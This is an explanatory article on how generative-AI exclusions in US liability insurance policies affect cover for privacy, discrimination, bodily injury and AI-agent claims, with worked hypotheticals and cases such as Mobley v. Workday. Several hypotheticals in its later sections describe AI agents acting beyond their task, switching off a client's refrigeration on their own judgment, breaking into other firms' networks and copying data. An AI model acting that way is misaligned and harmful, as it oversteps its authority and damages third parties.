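General liability policies already excluded many privacy claims about AI. If a clinic's chatbot reveals one patient's diagnosis to another, the Travelers form and the endorsement on Kirkland's policy would both exclude the claim. Most insurers have also adopted ISO's December 2023 cyber incident exclusion or something similar, according to *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* (Karg, 2026). ISO's version removes cover for personal and advertising injury, as well as physical harm, that results from unauthorized access, viruses and similar attacks.

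The cover that remained was mostly for claims about how a firm portrays people. Suppose a gym asks an image generator for a picture of "a happy customer" for its posters, and the face is recognizably a local teacher's. The teacher could sue the gym for invasion of privacy or for use of a likeness. The AI exclusion would remove cover for the first claim under the standard form and for the second under the Travelers form.

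The gym would have a better argument if it had used a real photograph of the teacher and only brightened the background with AI. The teacher would then be complaining that the gym used the photograph without permission, and would have the same complaint if the background had been left unchanged.

### Deepfakes made by outsiders

Big "I" says the new Coverage B exclusions are partly a response to deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). But general liability policies never covered most of the harm that deepfakes do to a business. If a fraudster imitates the owner's voice and persuades the bookkeeper to send $80,000 abroad, the business has lost its own money, and nobody is suing it. The same is true if a restaurant loses customers because a stranger posts a fake video of rats in its kitchen.

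A general liability policy becomes relevant when the business itself spreads the deepfake. Suppose an estate agent sees a fake video in which a rival appears to admit taking bribes, believes it and shares it on the firm's page. The rival sues for libel. The standard policy would cover the claim because the agent did not know the video was false. CG 40 48 would probably remove that cover even though the agent had never used AI, since its wording is not limited to the policyholder's own use of AI.

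A business can also be sued over content that an outsider faked in its name. If a scammer makes a fake advertisement in which a dental practice appears to insult a competitor, the competitor may sue the practice before anyone knows who made it. The practice should win because it did nothing wrong. Under the standard policy, the insurer would have to pay for the practice's lawyers as long as the complaint alleged that the practice had published the advertisement. If the policy has an AI exclusion, proving that the advertisement was a deepfake helps the practice against the competitor but gives the insurer a reason to stop paying for the defence.

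Companies that run online "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, would probably count as internet content or service providers, and so would have had no Coverage B cover for victims' privacy claims. Minnesota has banned the technology, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused xAI's request to block the ban. The policy pays damages, so a state's fines would generally fall outside it too.

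## Do the exclusions remove cover for discrimination by AI?

AI exclusions do not remove discrimination cover from most general liability policies, because those policies did not cover discrimination to begin with. A standard policy would have paid nothing toward *Mobley v. Workday*, a bias lawsuit over hiring software, even without an AI exclusion, although Policyholder Pulse lists it among the AI cases to which insurers are responding. AI exclusions can remove discrimination cover from general liability policies that an insurer has extended to include it, and from the separate policies firms buy for employment disputes.

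### Why a standard policy doesn't cover discrimination

Discrimination is not among the seven Coverage B offences in the standard form, or on the Travelers list printed in the City of Everett's *Commercial General Liability* policy. Coverage A seldom applies, because a person rejected by an employer or landlord may lose income or a home but rarely suffers a bodily injury, and distress alone usually does not count as one.

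A discrimination claim may still fall within the policy if it also fits a listed offence. If a landlord evicts a family because of its religion, the family can sue for wrongful eviction, which is on the list. A family the landlord refuses to accept as tenants has no such claim, because the offence applies only to premises "that a person occupies".

Some landlords' policies do not cover the evicted family's claim either. A Travelers policy sold to the owner of a New Jersey apartment building in 2021 has an endorsement that excludes personal injury arising out of discrimination on any ground the law protects. If a chatbot had picked the family for eviction, that endorsement would already exclude the claim, so an AI exclusion would make no difference. For a landlord without the discrimination endorsement, CG 40 47 would probably remove cover for the claim.

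An exclusion for employment-related practices is a second obstacle to cover for claims about jobs. It is a separate endorsement in the City of Kirkland's policy and part of the main form in the City of Everett's. The Travelers version applies to refusing to hire someone, and to practices such as evaluation, discrimination and libel. Suppose a recruiter receives language model output that wrongly lists a criminal conviction for a candidate. The candidate's libel claim would match a Coverage B offence, but the employment exclusion would probably remove cover for it even if the policy had no AI exclusion.

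The Travelers exclusion applies whether the insured is liable "as an employer or in any other capacity". It can therefore apply to a company that sells hiring software, even though that company would not have employed the candidate. The exclusion also applies if the software company has to reimburse an employer for damages.

### General liability policies that add discrimination

Kirkland's policy from AmGUARD, a Berkshire Hathaway company, appears to add discrimination to Coverage B by endorsement. An AI exclusion on a policy like that could remove cover the customer would otherwise have.

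The known Travelers forms do not add cover for discrimination. Travelers' *Excess Follow-Form and Umbrella Liability Insurance* (2016) leaves discrimination out of its definition of personal injury and repeats the employment exclusion. The Kentucky water district's umbrella policy, Travelers' *Excess Follow-Form and Umbrella Liability Insurance Policy* (2021), also has a separate discrimination exclusion. Travelers may add discrimination cover for some customers in other endorsements, so a business it insures still needs to check its own policy.

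An endorsement numbered PI-GLD-TS, which appears to come from Philadelphia Indemnity, shows how narrow the added cover can be. It extends "personal and advertising injury" to discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, age or national origin, but not disability. It does not apply to:

- discrimination that an insured intended, knew about or consented to
- anything related to employment or a job application
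- the sale or rental of a home or other premises
- discrimination that the law does not allow insurers to cover

It does not pay fines or penalties either. What remains is mostly unintentional discrimination against customers and other members of the public.

Suppose a dance school with this endorsement uses a language model to answer enquiries and offer free trial lessons. The model offers fewer trials to families with Hispanic names, nobody at the school notices, and a family sues for discrimination based on national origin. The insurer would probably have to defend the school and pay any damages.

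If the policy also has CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the insurer probably owes nothing. Both forms exclude "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, and the school's endorsement adds discrimination to the definition of that term, although neither form mentions discrimination.

The loss matters because the endorsement would otherwise cover many claims over biased software. A firm often doesn't know that its model treats one group worse, so the exception for deliberate discrimination does not apply. Once the firm finds out, the exception can apply. If the school had learned of the pattern from an audit and left the model running, the insurer could have refused later claims even without an AI exclusion.

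### Umbrella policies

Some umbrella policies define personal injury more broadly than the general liability policy beneath them. *Jostens v. Northfield* (1995) was a dispute over discrimination cover in a $5 million umbrella policy that Jostens had bought for $90,000. The insurer, Northfield, now belongs to Travelers.

If a firm's umbrella policy covers discrimination but the lower policy does not, an AI exclusion on the umbrella removes all the firm's cover for a claim that AI discriminated. The many AI exclusions that insurers have filed for umbrella policies therefore matter more for discrimination than for, say, libel.

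Jostens argued that its discrimination cover was illusory, but the court, in an opinion by Judge Davies, disagreed. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that a company may struggle to make the same argument about discrimination cover narrowed by an AI exclusion.

Other umbrella policies cover discrimination only if the underlying policy does. MOFB Insurance's 1983 endorsement, *Personal Injury*, works this way. Under such wording, an AI exclusion on the underlying policy would also remove the umbrella's cover for the same claims. GUARD's *Commercial Liability Umbrella* is based on ISO's umbrella form, so it probably starts from ISO's usual list of offences and covers discrimination only if an endorsement adds it.

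### Employment practices policies

Employers normally insure against discrimination claims with an employment practices policy. Berkshire Hathaway Specialty Insurance's *Employment Practices Liability Insurance* (2025), a brochure for one such policy, lists discrimination and "wrongful failure to employ or promote" among the wrongs the policy covers, with limits of up to $25 million. Berkshire therefore sells cover that would apply to many hiring claims, even though other parts of the group have filed AI exclusions for general liability.

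ISO's three AI forms do not amend employment practices policies, so a company can have CG 40 47 on its general liability policy and keep all its employment practices cover for biased hiring claims. But Fenwick reports that several insurers have introduced absolute AI exclusions for management liability policies, including employment practices policies. Berkley's form is the best-known example.

Suppose a haulage company uses software to rank applicants, and a 58-year-old driver it rejected sues for age discrimination. The defence costs $150,000, the case settles for $100,000, and the company has to pay the first $25,000 itself.

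| Policy | Insurer pays without an AI exclusion | Insurer pays with an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | $0 | $0 with CG 40 47 |
| Employment practices | $225,000 | Probably $0 with Berkley's wording |

The company would have a better case for making its insurer defend it if the driver also alleged that a manager had called him too old at an interview. That remark would be evidence of discrimination whether or not the company used software, so the insurer might have to defend the whole lawsuit.

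### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man in his 40s with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he alleges that its system for recommending applicants had a "disparate impact" based on race, age and disability. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally.

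Mobley's case depends on treating Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software, not as his prospective employer. HR Dive reports that he sued under three federal laws, one covering age, one covering disability, and one covering race and other characteristics.

The court preliminarily certified the age claim in May 2025, which let other applicants join. It identified a common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In January 2026 Workday argued unsuccessfully that the age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. In June Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

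Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

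A general liability policy would not cover a vendor in Workday's position, for the reasons above. An employment practices policy might not either, if it covers only claims by the vendor's own employees and applicants. Berkshire's also covers discrimination against third parties, which might include people who applied to the vendor's customers. The other policy that might apply is technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in a company's software or services.

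Each insurer could say that the claim belongs under the other policy. Fenwick calls this "classification risk", because cover can depend on how the plaintiff describes the claim. If both policies had an absolute AI exclusion, neither would cover the claim.

The new exclusions probably came too late to affect Mobley's own lawsuit, because coverage under both kinds of policy usually depends on when the claim was first made, and he sued in 2023. Insurers often treat later, related claims as part of the first one, so the claims of people who joined afterwards could also fall under the 2023 policies. A vendor that faces its first such lawsuit in 2027 would have to rely on its 2027 policies.

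The word "alleged" in Berkley's exclusion matters to employers. Workday says in its filings that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If an applicant wrongly accused one of the nearly 500 of using AI to reject them, an insurer with Berkley's wording could still try to deny the claim.

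### Is a ranking system generative AI?

Where a general liability policy does cover discrimination, ISO's exclusion may not apply to software that only ranks people. The three Workday features in dispute are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Like the simpler résumé ranker, they probably fall outside ISO's definition unless they run on a language model. The answer may differ among the three, since Workday says two different companies built them.

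Berkley's broader definition would probably include all three, while Hamilton's leaves the same doubt as ISO's.

The distinction could decide a claim against the dance school. If the school had used an older model that only scored enquiries from 1 to 10, it would have a good argument that ISO's exclusion did not apply and that its discrimination cover was intact.

### The SafeRent settlement

SafeRent sells landlords reports that score rental applicants. Mary Louis and other applicants sued the company in Massachusetts, alleging that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them, says the score did not factor in the vouchers, although public housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent. Landlords could not adjust the score to account for them.

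SafeRent argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. The plaintiffs and the US Department of Justice replied that the score still affected access to housing, and the judge let those claims proceed, according to Fortune (2024). SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. One of the two groups in the *Final Approval Order* (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) is Black and Hispanic voucher holders who were refused housing "because of their SafeRent Score".

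SafeRent's product is probably not generative AI under ISO's definition, because it produced a score and, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), a recommendation to accept or decline the applicant. If the software infers those results from data, it probably meets Berkley's definition.

A landlord or property manager sued over such a score might have cover under a real estate errors and omissions policy. CRES Insurance's *Discrimination Indemnity and Defense Coverage Endorsement* (2023) adds cover for damages and defence costs in discrimination suits. A real estate endorsement from CNA covers unintentional discrimination, which a claim about a biased score would usually allege.

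| Who is sued? | Why general liability does not respond | Policy most likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software company | The employment exclusion can apply even if it is not the employer | Technology errors and omissions, or employment practices with third-party cover |
| Employer that used the software | The employment exclusion applies | Employment practices |
| Tenant-screening company | Discrimination is not a listed offence | Technology or professional errors and omissions |
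| Landlord that used the score | The applicant never occupied the home | Real estate errors and omissions with discrimination cover, or employment practices with third-party cover |

Adding CG 40 47 to the general liability policy doesn't change cover for any of these four defendants, but adding an exclusion like Berkley's to the policy in the last column could remove their cover entirely.

Tenant-screening claims can also fall under an older exclusion. The New Jersey landlord's policy excludes injury arising out of violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on consumer reports. It also excludes any other injury alleged in the same lawsuit. If a tenant sued that landlord for wrongful eviction and also alleged misuse of a credit report, the insurer could refuse the whole claim without mentioning AI or discrimination.

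## What happens when an AI system or agent injures someone or damages property?

AI exclusions remove the most coverage when AI injures someone or damages property, because Coverage A pays for accidental injury and damage regardless of cause. CG 40 47 removes that coverage if the accident arises out of generative AI. CG 35 08 does the same in a separate products liability policy, while CG 40 48 does not change Coverage A. The exclusions remove less coverage for AI agents, which mostly put data and money at risk, because general liability policies never covered much of that loss.

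### A contractor's plan

The insurance broker Gallagher warns builders about CG 40 47 in an alert, *What construction companies should know*. It gives the example of an error that contributes to a structural failure. The error is in an AI-assisted shop drawing, which shows how to make and fit a part of the building. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, by the construction law firm Cohen Seglias, gives other examples, including flawed structural calculations, invented building specifications and mistaken project schedules.

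Suppose a contractor asks a language model how far apart to place the temporary props under a new concrete floor. The answer is wrong, and the floor collapses before the concrete sets. A subcontractor's employee breaks both legs and sues the contractor. The rubble also crushes a neighbour's van.

| Cost | Amount | Insurer pays without an AI exclusion | Insurer pays with CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
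| The worker's damages | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| The neighbour's van | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Lawyers for the contractor | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Rebuilding the floor | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |

The exclusion costs this contractor $740,000. The contractor would have had to pay for the floor anyway, because the standard form excludes damage to the part of a building the insured is working on.

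An AI exclusion may remove less coverage from a contractor that designs permanent structures, because many contractors' policies already exclude engineering and architectural services by endorsement. The insurer might have refused a claim over a badly designed beam even without the AI exclusion. These endorsements usually make an exception for the contractor's own construction methods, which would include temporary props.

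The exclusion can apply to a faulty safety instruction as well as a bad calculation. If the model wrote the site's safety briefing and left out the warning to stay off the floor until the concrete set, the worker's injury probably arises out of generative AI. Schedules are less certain. If the model's schedule told the crew to remove the props after two days instead of fourteen, the injury is closely linked to the AI. If the schedule only put the worker on site that day, the contractor has a much better argument for cover. An engineer's approval of the plan would probably not help the contractor, as Gallagher also points out.

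The policy that applies is the one in force when the accident happens, even if the AI made its mistake years earlier. Suppose a contractor used a language model in 2024 to size the brackets for a balcony rail, and the rail gives way in 2028. The contractor would claim under its 2028 policy. If that policy has CG 40 47, the contractor has no cover, even though its 2024 policy did not mention AI. Contractors can't avoid the exclusion entirely by giving up AI tools now, because it can still apply to claims over work they have already finished.

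### Makers with a separate products policy

Suppose a company that makes electric bicycles has a separate products liability policy. An engineer uses a coding assistant to write the charger's software, the charger overheats, and a customer's house burns down. Without an AI exclusion, the insurer would pay $400,000 for the house but nothing for the charger, which is the company's own product. If the policy included the CG 35 08 exclusion, the insurer wouldn't pay for the house either.

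The charger contains no AI, but that probably doesn't help the company. CG 35 08 excludes injury or damage arising out of generative AI, which can include harm from a fault introduced by a tool the company used in design. The insurer would still have to show that the faulty code came from the assistant. If a bad battery cell started the fire, the company keeps its coverage.

A firm with a separate products policy often has a general liability policy that excludes products claims, so the general liability policy won't cover the damage to the house either. The firm is still covered for accidents at the factory, because CG 35 08 changes only the products policy.

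### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

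California's courts have since grouped the case with similar ones. *Order Re* (2026), on the request to coordinate them, lists *Raine* among the lawsuits. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group included 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

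OpenAI's insurance policies are not public, but under a standard policy, death counts as bodily injury, and negligence and defective products are ordinary grounds for a Coverage A claim. The insurer's best objection is probably that there was no accident. The plaintiffs' lawyer Matthew Bergman, quoted by Focal News, calls the features at issue "deliberate design decisions". An insurer could use that kind of allegation to argue that the lawsuit describes deliberate acts, as Meta's insurers did successfully in Delaware.

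The objection is weaker if the complaint also alleges negligence, as the Raines' does, because a company can choose a design deliberately without expecting anyone to die. But in October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the families, announced three lawsuits whose claims include deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. A standard policy would not pay damages for a death the insured intended, although the insurer might still have to defend the whole lawsuit because of the negligence claims.

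The families and OpenAI also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. An ordinary general liability policy covers injuries from both, so the answer may affect only which limit applies. It matters more under a separate products policy, which generally doesn't apply to products still in the insured's physical possession or to unfinished work. A chatbot runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the insurer could refuse the claim even without CG 35 08.

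If CG 40 47 applied, it would remove all the remaining cover, including legal defence costs, which in a long case could exceed the policy's limit. The exclusion would be especially hard on a developer that was not to blame. If a chatbot played no part in a death, the exclusion should not apply, but because the complaint alleges that it did, the developer might have to pay for its own defence and then try to recover the cost from the insurer.

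ISO's exclusion can't apply to Adam's death, because he died before insurers could attach it to a policy. It could apply to more recent deaths, such as that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 and whose father is also suing OpenAI. A developer that renewed its policy in January 2026 with CG 40 47 attached would have had no coverage for a death that April.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Ordinary businesses could face smaller claims of the same kind. Suppose a health food shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a herbal pill is safe to take with a heart drug, and the customer is hospitalized. Unless the shop's policy excludes health advice, its insurer would have to defend the shop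 and pay damages up to the policy limit. If the policy included CG 40 47, the insurer would not have to do either.

### An inspection camera that passes defective goods

Suppose a factory has an inspection camera like the one Lyons describes. It misses cracked handles on 5,000 kettles, and twelve customers burn themselves. Their claims come to $600,000, and the factory spends another $200,000 on recalling and replacing the kettles.

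A standard policy would pay the $600,000 but not the $200,000, because it excludes the cost of recalls and damage to the insured's own products. If the camera can only pass or reject a kettle, ISO's exclusion probably does not apply and the insurer still owes the $600,000.

If this policy had an absolute exclusion like Berkley's, it would probably provide none of that coverage, because Berkley's definition of AI includes such cameras.

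The factory could still argue that the camera did not cause the harm, because it did not crack the handles. If the factory had never inspected its kettles before it installed the camera, the cracked ones would have reached customers anyway. The insurer has a stronger case if the camera replaced an employee who used to find cracks like these.

The policy's limits matter more as the number of injuries grows. If forty burned customers claim a total of $2 million, a factory with limits of $1 million per occurrence and $2 million per year might recover $1 million or $2 million, depending on how many occurrences a court counts. Many courts count occurrences by their cause, and one badly set camera looks like a single cause, so the factory might have only $1 million of cover even without an AI exclusion.

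### Robots and vehicles

Suppose a hotel robot delivers meals, and a language model turns spoken orders into driving commands. The robot is told to "wait by the elevator", but the model misunderstands, and the robot drives into the elevator and knocks over a guest. The standard general liability policy covers the guest's claim. The CG 40 47 exclusion would probably remove that coverage, because the model generated the command that caused the injury.

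The result could change if the language model only talks to guests and separate navigation software steers the robot. The hotel could then argue that the robot's generative AI had nothing to do with the collision. It would also have a good argument if the model's command was correct but the brakes failed.

If the robot injures one of the hotel's own employees, the AI exclusion makes no difference, because the standard form already excludes that claim. The employee would normally claim under workers' compensation insurance.

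The exclusion also removes little coverage from companies that run driverless taxis, because the standard form's vehicle exclusion already applies to them and they rely on vehicle insurance instead. The standard form has a similar exclusion for aircraft, which insurers can apply to drones. But it treats forklifts as "mobile equipment" and generally covers the injuries they cause, so a warehouse whose forklifts follow a language model's instructions could lose coverage.

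A company that makes a driving system but does not own or operate the cars could have products liability coverage for a crash. If the system meets ISO's definition of generative AI, CG 40 47 would remove that coverage, or CG 35 08 would if the company insures its products separately.

### Why most of an agent's mistakes were never covered

An AI agent carries out tasks in other software, such as sending emails, moving files and placing orders. When it makes a mistake, the victim often loses data or money, and neither is tangible property.

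Since 2001, the definition of property damage in ISO's standard form has stated that "electronic data is not tangible property". Insurance Practice's *Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability* (2015) reprints the definition. Data includes programs as well as information, so deleting a client's software or accounts is not property damage under this definition.

Later editions also exclude damages arising out of the loss or corruption of data, or the inability to use it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013), this exclusion complements the definition, because some courts had blurred the line between tangible and intangible property. It can also remove coverage for losses that meet the definition. If an agent overwrites the control software of an office building's lift and the lift stands idle for a week, the loss of use counts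 as property damage because a lift is tangible property. But the loss came from damaged data, so the exclusion probably applies.

Rough Notes' *Risk Management* illustrates the rule with a moving company whose employees disrupted a client's computers, and the client lost data. The company had a general liability policy with high limits, but the policy did not treat data as property. The user of an AI agent that deleted the same data would be in the same position.

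Some insurers restore part of the cover for data loss. An endorsement in the City of Everett's records limits the exclusion to data loss that does not result from physical injury to tangible property. Under that wording, movers who dropped and broke a client's server would have cover for the lost data. An AI agent that deletes files does not physically damage the server, so the endorsement would not help its user.

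ISO also sells data coverage through a separate form, CG 00 65, which PropertyCasualty360 describes in *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015). The three AI endorsements do not list CG 00 65 among the forms they change, so they would not remove this coverage from a business that bought it.

General liability policies never covered the cost of an AI agent's bad purchase. If a builder's agent orders 10,000 bricks instead of 1,000, the builder has wasted its own money. If the builder refuses the bricks and the supplier sues for the price, the supplier is seeking payment of a debt rather than compensation for injury or property damage.

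The same usually applies if an agent breaks into another company's computers and copies its customer list. The data rule already blocks coverage, and so does an exclusion that ISO introduced in 2014 for access to, or disclosure of, confidential information. Carlton Fields' *Standard CGL Policy Form Adds Data Breach Coverage Exclusion* reports that regulators in almost every state approved the exclusion.

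### When an agent causes physical harm

An agent's mistake becomes a Coverage A claim once it injures a person or damages something tangible. Suppose a maintenance company's agent turns off the refrigeration in a client's warehouse to save electricity, and $300,000 of fish spoils. The fish is tangible property, so the standard policy probably covers the claim. The insurer might argue that the temperature setting is data and the agent corrupted it. The company could reply that the system's data was intact and the agent gave a bad command.

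Data loss can also lead to an injury. Suppose a caterer's AI agent deletes a note about a child's nut allergy while tidying a school's meal records, and the child has a severe reaction. The 2013 edition of the standard form exempts bodily injury from its data exclusion, so the caterer has cover for the child's claim. CG 40 47 would remove that cover, because an exception to one exclusion does not override another.

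The table assumes that each agent runs on a language model and that the insured uses the 2013 form.

| What the agent does | Resulting loss | Cover without an AI exclusion | Cover with CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a client's accounts | The cost of recreating them | No | No |
| Orders the wrong materials | Money | No | No |
| Copies another firm's customer list | Lost business | Usually no | No |
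| Turns off a warehouse's refrigeration | Spoiled fish | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Deletes an allergy note | A child's allergic reaction | Yes | Probably no |
| Breaks into a factory's network and stops a cooling pump | A cracked furnace | No if the policy has a cyber incident exclusion, otherwise probably yes | Probably no |

The cracked furnace is physical damage, but the ISO cyber incident exclusion that Karg describes already applies to physical harm from unauthorized access. Adding an AI exclusion to a policy that already has the cyber exclusion would not affect the claim.

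If the policy has neither exclusion, the insurer might argue that the break-in was not an accident because the agent did it on purpose. This argument seems weak, because the standard exclusion concerns injury that the insured expected or intended, and software is not an insured. A court would therefore look at what the people running the company expected. The insurer would have a much better case if their logs showed the agent breaking into other networks the week before and they left it running.

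### Contracts that require insurance

An AI exclusion may put a business in breach of a contract that requires it to carry general liability insurance. The City of Santa Ana, for example, has required a consultant to carry coverage on ISO's CG 00 01 form for bodily injury, property damage and completed operations, with a limit of at least $1 million per occurrence. The consultant also had to require its subcontractors to carry the same coverage. According to Gallagher, most construction contracts don't address AI exclusions.

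It is unclear whether a contractor whose policy includes CG 40 47 meets a requirement like Santa Ana's. The contractor could argue that it bought the named form with the right limit, and that general liability policies normally come with extra exclusions. The city could reply that it asked for bodily injury coverage and got a policy that excludes some bodily injuries. The contractor's position seems stronger if the contract only names a form and a limit than if it forbids endorsements that reduce coverage.

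A contractor found to have broken a promise to buy insurance may owe the client whatever the missing insurance would have paid, and its general liability policy generally won't cover that debt. Clients often check only a certificate of insurance, which briefly summarizes the policies and their limits and may not mention an AI exclusion. Gallagher says such coverage gaps often come to light only after a loss.

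An AI exclusion on a subcontractor's policy also affects the firms above the subcontractor. Suppose a steel subcontractor uses a language model to write a lifting plan, a beam falls on a pedestrian, and the pedestrian sues both the subcontractor and the general contractor for $800,000. If neither firm's policy has an AI exclusion and the general contractor is an additional insured on the subcontractor's policy, the subcontractor's insurer defends both firms and pays first.

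If only the subcontractor's policy has CG 40 47, the subcontractor has no cover and the general contractor has to claim on its own policy. The subcontractor may have promised to reimburse the general contractor. General liability policies often cover such a promise when it concerns someone's injury, but CG 40 47 would remove that cover too, so the general contractor could recover only what the subcontractor can afford to pay.

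If both policies have CG 40 47, neither insurer pays, even if the general contractor never used AI. Levine and colleagues recommend transferring AI risk by becoming an additional insured on business partners' policies, but this works only if those policies have no AI exclusion.

To avoid the problem, a client can require a policy without a generative AI exclusion and ask for copies of the endorsements as well as the certificate. Jones Day suggests that policyholders negotiate exceptions for bodily injury and property damage. With both exceptions, CG 40 47 would remove cover only for personal and advertising injury, as CG 40 48 already does. A contractor could therefore ask its insurer to replace CG 40 47 with CG 40 48. An insurer that has already filed both forms may find that easier than writing an exception and filing it with the state.

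## Why do insurers want these claims out, and what replaces the cover?

Insurers say they cannot yet price AI claims, and they fear that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Media and other policies can replace much of the libel and copyright cover that an exclusion removes. Few of them pay for bodily injury or property damage, so a business that wants that cover back usually needs a narrower exclusion or a policy written for AI risks.

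### The insurers' case

General liability insurers base their premiums largely on past claims. They have decades of records on customers who slip in shops, but almost none on customers hurt by a chatbot's advice. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in October 2026 that AI liability was "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). In other words, insurers have been selling liability policies without charging for AI claims. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re had concluded in February that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks", CSIS reports.

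The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. By CSIS's count, generative AI clearly failed three and clearly passed only one. All three failures concerned the difficulty of estimating claims. The association considers older kinds of AI easier to insure because their jobs are narrower and their mistakes more predictable. That supports ISO's decision to exclude only generative AI and weighs against absolute exclusions like Berkley's.

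CSIS lists four AI losses to show how hard such losses are to predict. The smallest is the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over its chatbot's promise, and the largest is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The other two are a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and Wolf River's claim against Google. A standard general liability policy would have covered none of the four, so they are poor evidence of what a builder's or a restaurant's AI claims will cost.

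Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, quoted by CSIS, found that insurers collect little data on this when they sell a policy. They could fix part of the problem by asking customers, as the insurer Beazley now does.

The lack of records matters more because many AI accidents could happen at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

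Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $5 million in total, and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the shops use the same chatbot, and each year there is a 1% chance that it gives dangerous advice leading to a $50,000 claim against every shop. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $500 million.

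A shared mistake is less likely to hit general liability insurers than some other insurers, because it has to injure someone, damage something or lead to a listed offence. It could still happen if, for example, hundreds of health food shops used the same model and all their customers were wrongly advised that the same herbal pill was safe to take with heart medicine.

ISO's forms exclude more than this fear justifies, because they also remove cover for an isolated accident involving one shop, which an insurer could easily afford to cover. More exclusions may follow. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was drafting some for AI agents. CSIS does not specify which policies they would change.

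### How many lawsuits there are

The most quoted figure for AI litigation is that US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. It comes from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, and appears in a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The total number of lawsuits had only just passed 700 by the end of that period, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). If the 978% is growth in the running total, as CSIS says, there were about 65 lawsuits at the start. *Gallagher Re* (2026), another summary of the report, applies the percentage to new filings, which would make the starting number even smaller.

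AI litigation is growing, but estimates of how much vary with what is counted. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) lists 7 federal cases for 2022, 22 for 2024 and 94 for 2025. The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) recorded 73 new cases in the first half of 2026, which it puts at 86% of its 2025 total, implying about 85 cases that year. According to CSIS, the research firm Wolfe Research estimates about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits for 2025.

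Many of these lawsuits have little to do with general liability insurance. In Testudo's data, 11.9% of cases alleged patent infringement and 11.2% copyright infringement, which the standard policy mostly excludes. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims, which, according to Risk & Insurance, concerned privacy and the misuse of personal data rather than physical injury.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". This reassures insurers only a little, because people injured in 2026 may not sue until 2028.

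### The critics' case

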